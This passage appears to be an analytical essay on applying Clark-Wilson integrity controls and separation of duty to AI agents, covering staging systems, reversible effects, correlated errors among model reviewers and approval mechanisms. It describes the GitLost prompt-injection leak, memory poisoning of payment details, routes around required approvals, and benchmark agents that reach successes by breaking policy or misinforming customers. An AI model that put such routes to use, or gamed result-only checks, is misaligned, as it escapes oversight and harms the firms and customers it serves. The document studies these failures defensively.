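| I6 | The agent's authority stays within the task's purpose, resources, destinations, capabilities and time limit. |
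| I7 | Records of dependence survive summarising, encoding and other transformations. |
| I8 | A person's approval covers one item, action, destination and period. |
| I9 | Decisions, effects, approvals, violations and recoveries leave a permanent record. |

Several of these resemble Clark and Wilson's rules. I5 partly matches E1 because it brings every change under control, I6 limits permissions as E2 does, and I9 requires a log as C4 does. I1 and I7 are closer to the secrecy labels in FIDES and CaMeL.

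The commit has to survive a crash. Cordon first writes a manifest that lists the staged changes, the pending messages and the validation result. It then moves the files into the real workspace if they still match the manifest, and releases the messages separately. If the system crashes before any command has run, Cordon aborts the task. If commands have partly run, a person must review what happened. If it crashes during validation, Cordon validates again. If it crashes after writing the manifest, Cordon finishes the job when the files still match and rolls back when they do not. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

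### What the Cordon tests show

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an agent would do something unsafe, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. An ordinary agent did so in all 45. Defences modelled on existing designs stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

The comparison favours Cordon, because its designers built the tasks around the kinds of risk it checks for and wrote the versions of the rival defences. Every task also contained a violation, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 45 too. Cordon was also tested on harmless work. On part of τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, the completion rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, the rate was 100% with and without Cordon.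 These results show that Cordon does more than refuse everything, but they do not show how often it would raise false alarms in a company's daily work.

The risky tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds when an approver accepted the risky actions and 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected them. The model also produced 24–28% less text with Cordon, partly because Cordon stopped some unsafe tasks early.

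Undoing a failed task took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly afterwards in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences and failed in all 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12.

Cordon's nine invariants are general, so they do not establish the business-specific validity that C2 requires. The false $50 refund could satisfy all of them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, that a task commits only if it meets its requirements and preserves "all semantic invariants". Somebody would have to write those invariants for each business, which raises the 1987 concerns about certification again.

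### Effects that nobody can undo

An outbox can delay an email but cannot recall it once it is sent, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's effects into three main classes. The system runs reversible actions at once and undoes them if the task fails. It holds back bufferable changes, such as some writes to local files, and discards them if the task fails. It also holds back irreversible actions, such as emails and bank transfers, until the task commits.

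An agent might book a flight, a hotel and a car, and then email a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and never sends the email. The cancellation does not fully reverse the hotel booking, because the hotel has already received it and may charge a fee.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 messages that should not have gone out, for instance because a later step failed. Atomix sent none of them, and it sent all 500 valid messages in a matching test. A system that relied only on undoing actions afterwards sent 400 of the 500 invalid messages. When the researchers deliberately put email in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300, so somebody has to certify the classification as well.

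A transaction with two irreversible actions can also be left half finished. If the shop's bank sends a refund and the email service then fails, the customer has the money but no explanation. Atomix can retry the email and report what happened, but it cannot make both actions succeed or fail together unless the bank and the email service support this.

Holding a message also limits what the agent can do. The agent is notified that Atomix has queued the email, but the supplier can't reply until it is sent. If the agent needs that reply before its next step, it has to commit the first message before anyone can check the rest of the task. A long negotiation is therefore a series of irreversible commits, and staging protects it much less than it protects a set of file edits.

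The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking a person to confirm irreversible actions, but warns that some users may click through the requests without reading them.

### Whether checking the result is enough

If Cordon can examine a task's effects before they become permanent, perhaps nobody needs to certify the steps that produced them. The agent could take any action in a sandbox, and the firm would run only the equivalent of an integrity verification procedure (IVP) at the end.

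Chen and colleagues give a general reason why this cannot always work. Let *H* be the history of a task and π(*H*) the part of it that a check can observe. If a proper history *H* and an improper one *H*′ satisfy π(*H*) = π(*H*′), the check gives the same result for both. For example, the shop may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying a refund, but the accounts may show the same $50 entry whether or not the agent did so.

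In practice, agents sometimes reach the required result by improper means. τ-bench judges agents mainly by their results, and *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checked how three models had achieved theirs. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking the shop's policy or misinforming the customer. By the benchmark's own score, the models succeeded on all four attempts at 18–58% of the tasks. Excluding the improper successes reduced this to 2–24%.

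These figures probably reflect poor service more than damaged records. Many of the violations concerned what the agent told the customer, and they were judged by another language model, GPT-5. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a later version of the benchmark, where 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores violated at least one required procedure. But one very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which would hardly matter to most shops.

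A shop can make some of the procedure visible in the result. It could provide a Verify tool that checks a customer's identity and writes a record that no other tool can create. The Refund tool would then pay only if that record exists. Clark and Wilson suggested the same method for enforcing the order of steps in a purchase. The method works for any step a tool can confirm, but not for a requirement such as explaining the returns policy honestly.

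Checking the result is more convincing for code. If a coding agent works in a sealed sandbox with no secrets and no network, the commands it tried hardly matter, because the firm can discard the sandbox and examine only the proposed change. That review can replace certifying the command line, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is good, since faulty code can pass every test.

### Where the approach is practical today

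| Work | Practical now? | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, bookings and account changes | Yes, through narrow tools | False information within the limits |
| Code written in a sandbox | Yes, if the agent can only propose changes | Faulty code that passes the checks |
| Messages to outsiders | Partly, with limits on recipients and content | False or confidential content |
| Command line on live systems | Only for a limited set of commands | Harmful changes the rules did not foresee |

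The approach is most practical for routine business operations because the firm already knows what a valid refund or booking looks like. Ordinary programmers can build the tools, and the checks do not depend on which model the agent uses. The main requirement is that the agent has no other way to change the records.

GitHub already offers a version of this approach for code, and it does not require a definition of correct code. The company's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that can read a project but cannot change it directly. The system holds an agent's proposed changes until it has finished. The system then checks that each change is of a permitted type, enforces limits such as three proposals per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links before releasing anything.

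These checks still depend on sensible settings. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. Someone could post a public message that steered an agent with access to private projects into leaking their contents in a public comment. The agent was allowed to comment, so limiting its types of action was not enough. It also needed narrower read permissions or labels on what it had read.

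Unrestricted command lines on live systems remain the hardest case. CXI makes them safer by allowing only commands that trusted code has built, and Cordon does so by running commands on a copy first. Neither gives the agent the full freedom of an experienced administrator, who may need to try an unfamiliar command on the real system during an emergency. For such work, a firm can limit the agent's account and keep good backups, but it cannot yet certify that whatever the agent does will leave the system in a valid state.

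## Whether separation of duty works when the workers are AI agents

A certified refund tool can limit what a shop loses to a false story about a broken lamp, but it takes a second party to discover that the story is false. Businesses have long used separation of duty for this purpose. A shop that uses AI agents can add a second party in seconds, seemingly at almost no cost, by starting another copy of the same model. Whether the copy helps depends on why a second person does.

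### What makes separation work among people

In the report edited by Katzke and Ruthberg, the 1987 workshop's group on correspondence with reality called separation of duty weak when two people do exactly the same thing, such as both typing the same figures to catch keying errors. Separation is much stronger when two people reach the same result by different processes. For example, a storekeeper who counts parts on a shelf and a clerk who reads an invoice are unlikely to make the same mistake.

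Donn Parker and Peter Neumann added that the people should have conflicting motives. The storekeeper has to answer for any shortage in the storeroom, so he has a reason not to record parts that never arrived, even if the invoice clerk would like him to. Participants suggested four ways to strengthen separation:

- divide the work into smaller steps for more people;
- choose the people for each transaction at random;
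- rotate staff without warning;
- reduce the value of the assets that any one person can reach.

Clark and Wilson called separation of duty "probably the least well understood part of the model". They had no way to measure its results and listed this as a topic for research. They thought a computer could check that the people doing different steps came from separate groups, but that a person would usually have to judge whether their motives conflicted.

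### Separation by role and by transaction

The purchase of parts used static separation, in which the firm divides the permissions in advance. The invoice clerk, for example, can never run Order or Receive. This is easy to enforce, but it needs four people, and the work stops when one of them is ill.

Dynamic separation lets one person hold several permissions but not use them on the same transaction. Ravi Sandhu proposed a notation for this in *Transaction Control Expressions for Separation of Duties* (1988). The rule for a check might be:

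prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk

Each step names an action and the role that may perform it, and each step normally needs a different person. If Ann prepares a check and Bob approves it, the expression for that check becomes:

prepare • Ann; approve • Bob; issue • clerk

Ann cannot issue this check, but she can issue one that another clerk prepared. The notation can also require several supervisors to approve the same check. Sandhu attached the expression to the check rather than the cash account because a check's history is short, while an account's history keeps growing.

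In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Michael Nash and Keith Poland described a dynamic rule that businesses used and argued that the Orange Book's mechanisms alone could not enforce it. Later writers credit them with a version of dynamic separation in which a person may have permission for every step but may not act twice on the same item.

These rules compare names. If "agent 1" prepares a check and "agent 2" approves it, the names differ, but both agents may be the same model with the same instructions. To detect this, a firm would need to record which model each identity uses and have the rules compare models too.

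It would also need to record who controls each agent. The workshop's group on identity verification wanted people who delegate work to transfer access explicitly, instead of letting someone else work under their identity. The log could then list a clerk and his agent separately. But the two should still count as one party under rule C3's separation of duty, because otherwise the invoice clerk could have his agent enter a false order and delivery and then process the invoice himself.

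### Two copies of one model

Suppose two reviewers check every invoice, and each misses a false one with probability *p*. If their misses have correlation *r*, then:

probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The reviewers' misses are independent when *r* is 0, and they always miss the same invoices when *r* is 1. If *p* is 0.10, 1% of false invoices get past both reviewers when *r* is 0, and 6.4% do when *r* is 0.6. The second reviewer therefore catches nine-tenths of the first one's misses when *r* is 0 but only about a third when *r* is 0.6.

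The table also includes two less reliable reviewers whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's.

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Equally good, some shared mistakes | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| Equally good, many shared mistakes | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| Always makes the same mistakes | 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
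| Worse but independent | 25% | 0 | 2.5% |
| Much worse but independent | 50% | 0 | 5.0% |

A second reviewer who misses a quarter of all false invoices can catch more of the ones the first reviewer missed than a second reviewer who misses only a tenth, if the more accurate one tends to miss the same invoices as the first reviewer.

Two copies of a model have had the same training, so an invoice that misleads one will probably mislead the other. They also lack the storekeeper's conflicting motive. Telling one copy to act as a suspicious auditor may help it find more errors, but it still has no job to lose and isn't accountable for a storeroom. Choosing copies at random or rotating them adds little, because any copy would probably respond in much the same way. Of the workshop's four suggestions, limiting the value each worker can reach carries over best, because it works whether the worker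 is a person or an AI agent.

Copies of an AI agent can still divide work usefully if they see different evidence. One copy could read the supplier's email while another sees only the order and the delivery record. A hostile instruction in the email then cannot directly reach the second copy, and the two are less likely to make the same mistake. Most of this benefit disappears if the first copy passes on the email or a summary that repeats its claims.

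### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using models from two companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time, which is not surprising because Meta appears to have built one on a close relative of the other.

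Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and on those questions they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. Clark and Wilson had worried that a computer could not tell whether two accounts belonged to one person. A firm that buys two models under different brands may have similar difficulty telling whether they are independent.

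More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar, and that training models to follow instructions makes the trend worse. Two more accurate reviewers can still miss less together. If *p* falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while *r* stays at 0.6, the chance that both miss falls from 6.4% to 3.1%. But the second reviewer still catches only about 38% of what the first one misses.

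Choosing the same wrong answer differs slightly from *r* because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring, among cases in which at least one model is wrong, the proportion in which both give the same wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, this proportion ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs of models.

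For comparison, suppose that the two invoice reviewers always make the same wrong decision when both miss a false invoice. When *r* is 0, 19% of false invoices are missed by at least one reviewer and 1% by both, so the proportion is 1 ÷ 19, or about 0.05. When *r* is 0.6, the figures are 13.6% and 6.4%, so the proportion is 6.4 ÷ 13.6, or about 0.47. The study's figures cannot be converted directly into values of *r*, because models that make many errors share more of them by chance. But their range is wide enough to suggest that some pairs give a real second opinion and others give much less.

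A smaller test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. They were also confident in the wrong answers they shared, so a user could not have caught these errors by looking for low confidence. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

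Some of this overlap probably comes from hard questions or faulty answer keys. That matters for explaining why models fail alike, but a firm loses the same money whether two reviewers share a bias or the false invoice was hard to spot. A more serious limitation is that these studies used exam questions and similar tasks, so they do not show how often two models would approve the same false invoice. A firm would have to test its own pair of models on its own invoices.

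### More agents without more separation

Adding an agent may not create a second check. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority replication, in which a new agent can do the same things alone, from authority separation, in which two parties must take part. A firm that gives a second agent permission to run Pay replicates authority, because either agent can then pay alone. It separates authority if it requires one agent to request a payment and the other to approve it.

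The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and worked out how many parties each outcome required in three coding agents.

| Agent and setting | Outcomes it could bring about | Outcomes needing at least two parties |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, asks a reviewing model | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
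| OpenCode, build or plan | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 473 |

Full access in Codex added only two outcomes, but it let the agent bring about every outcome alone. OpenCode's plan setting restricted the main agent's ordinary file editing, but the agent could still make the same changes from the command line. In both Codex and OpenCode, an agent could also start other agents with as much authority as it had.

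This is a good way to find routes around a required approval, but it counts parties without measuring how independent they are. Codex gets the same score whether the second party is the user or another model, although the two may catch very different mistakes. The score corresponds to the part of separation that Clark and Wilson thought a computer could check. Someone still has to judge whether the parties would fail in different ways.

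### Programs and independent sources as the second party

An ordinary program is often a better second party than another model. A persuasive email, for example, has no effect on the program's checks, and any faults in the program are unlikely to match the model's. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a test of a system that combined a sandbox with separate roles for planning, approving, executing and auditing. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, though the system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

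A program can serve as an independent check only if the agent it checks doesn't supply all its data. If one agent can enter the order, the delivery and the invoice, Bill will compare three records from the same source and find that they agree. At least one record has to come from somewhere else, such as a storekeeper who has counted the parts.

TMA-NM, the memory defence in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies this idea to what an agent remembers. Suppose an agent saves a supplier's new bank account number from an email. Weeks later, the note may look like the agent's own knowledge. TMA-NM records the source when the agent saves the note and keeps that label on any summary of it. When the agent tries to pay the supplier, TMA-NM checks where the account number came from.

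1. If the number did not come from an untrusted memory, the payment may go ahead.
2. If it did, the payment may go ahead when at least two independent trusted sources support the number, such as an internal registry and a confirmation from the bank.
3. Without two such sources, the user must authorize this particular payment. The authorization names the tool, the account and the amount, and works only once.
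4. Otherwise TMA-NM blocks the payment.

Ten emails with the same account number would not satisfy the second step, because repetition by untrusted sources does not count as confirmation. An agent also cannot make the number trustworthy by rewording the note.

In tests with eight models, TMA-NM blocked every attack and still allowed the legitimate tasks. Attacks that disguised a memory's source succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. A program checked all 3,270 possible states of a small mathematical model of the system and found no violations. Extending this result to systems of any size relies partly on an argument made by hand.

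These results assume that TMA-NM labels every source correctly. Someone also has to decide which sources are independent. If the internal registry and the bank both took the account number from the same forged form, they would count as two sources but provide only one piece of evidence. A firm can require a third source, but this causes more delays, and that source may have relied on the same form too.

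### Approval of the exact transaction

Separation of duty can still fail with two careful, independent approvers if the system pays something other than what they approved. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who approve a payment on a screen that does not match the file the firm later sends to the bank. A supplier's account number can also change after someone has approved the invoice.

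Their remedy is to attach the approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the transaction. For the $1,200 payment for parts, those details would include the payer, the recipient's account, the amount and the currency. Changing any of them produces a different hash.

1. The system calculates the hash, and the approver approves that exact payment.
2. The system reserves the money, so that another payment cannot use it.
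3. It issues a permission that is valid for a short time and for this payment only.
4. The payment software checks that the details still match, uses up the permission and sends the money.

In a payment system designed by the company ChainIT, an agent may make payments within agreed limits without asking anyone. A person with independent authority must approve the exact payment if it involves a new recipient, a changed account or a larger amount. ChainIT's paper describes the design but does not test it. However, other systems use a similar mechanism, including Context-to-Execution Integrity, which blocks an action if its details have changed since the checks.

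Attaching approval to the exact transaction protects an existing separation of duty, but it does not make the approvers more independent or better informed. If both approvers believe a false invoice for $1,200, the system will still pay the fraudster the $1,200 they approved.

### Agents that write and run programs

Clark and Wilson did not want anyone who created or certified a program to run it on live data, and rule E4 enforces part of this restriction. In 1987, writing a new payment program was a programmer's project. A coding agent can write a program and run it a minute later, so this restriction now applies to everyday work.

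*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running agents that build their own tools. One of the system's design rules is that whoever authors an effect may not authorize it.

- An agent may edit a Makefile, which is a list of commands for building software, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the text the person read, so any later edit cancels it.
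- An agent may build a program, but running it requires a separate permission.
- An agent may give permissions to the agents it starts, but never to itself. A new agent's permissions cannot exceed those of the agent that started it.

L3M also uses separation to protect secrecy, by barring any process that can read private data from sending data out. For example, a step that works on private source code has no network access.

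L3M appears to break E4 by letting an agent write a small "sealed" program and then use it as a tool. L3M checks the program automatically, and no other agent or person has to certify it. L3M allows this because the program can use only the permissions the agent already has.

This exception seems reasonable. Suppose an agent writes a program that runs Bill on 100 invoices. Bill still checks each invoice, and the agent could have made the same 100 calls itself. A new version of Bill is different, because it would change the accounts using rules the agent wrote. E4 matters most when a program can do something that its author could not otherwise do.

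A firm might ask another copy of the model to certify the new version, but this is risky. In the earlier change to Pay, the programmer forgot to credit a discount to the owners' stake. If a model made this mistake, a copy of it could easily overlook the same step. A test that checks whether the books balance would catch the mistake every time, and an accountant might notice cases that the test did not cover. The agent can still write the program, as long as someone or something that checks it in a different way certifies it.

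L3M itself uses models as reviewers for actions that it cannot undo or limit in advance.

1. The reviewer reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, then judges whether it is safe.
2. If the reviewer considers it safe, the agent may go ahead.
3. If not, the agent may withdraw the action, find a safer way to do the work, or defend its choice.
4. If the two still disagree, a person decides. When nobody is available, L3M rejects the action by default.

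The reviewer has no tools, so it cannot carry out the action itself. By default it runs on a smaller model than the agent does, but L3M uses the agent's own model when no smaller one is set up.

This procedure saves time because people review only the actions on which the two models disagree. However, if the models' errors are correlated, they can agree on a mistake, and no person will see it. With *p* at 0.10 and *r* at 0.6, a reviewer would approve 64% of the mistakes that the agent had failed to notice, compared with 10% for an independent reviewer. Having a person examine a random sample of the approved actions would at least let the firm estimate how many mistakes both models were missing.

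Eisenach and colleagues rely mainly on the agent's limited permissions for protection, rather than on the reviewer, and acknowledge that the agent can still do something bad within those limits. L3M's mathematical proofs likewise cover what an agent's tools can do, not whether using them is wise.

### What a human approver adds

A person's mistakes are likely to be less correlated with an agent's, because a person has different experience from a model, can be held responsible, and can look at things outside the computer. In the invoice example, a person whose errors are independent of the agent's is a better second reviewer than the copy with *r* at 0.6 if they miss fewer than 64% of false invoices.

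That is a low standard, but a tired person who clicks "approve" without reading will not meet it. By default, Gemini CLI requires the user's confirmation for 473 of the 552 outcomes in the *AuthorityLens* study. Such a broad rule probably produces many routine requests, although this count does not measure how often a typical user sees one. Systems such as L3M, which let agents perform reversible actions freely, leave people more time for each remaining request.

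The person also needs information that did not come from the agent. L3M shows people the effect of an action instead of a raw command, which makes the request easier to understand. But Eisenach and colleagues note that a model's explanation can omit where a value came from. A treasurer who approves a new bank account after reading the agent's summary of an email is relying on the same email as the agent. Calling the supplier on a number already in the firm's records would give the treasurer independent evidence.

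A hash proves which text or payment the treasurer approved, but not whether the treasurer read it carefully. Even a person who reads every line of a long program may miss an error, so automatic tests remain useful alongside human approval.

People can also have bad motives, which is why businesses first separated their duties. If the invoice clerk directs an agent and then approves its requests, the clerk's approval does not add a second party. The approver should be someone who did not give the agent its task and does not benefit from the payment.

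A firm could let Bill and Pay handle routine invoices from known suppliers and ask the treasurer only about new suppliers and changed bank details. The treasurer would get fewer requests, and a phone call could prevent a payment that the firm might never recover.
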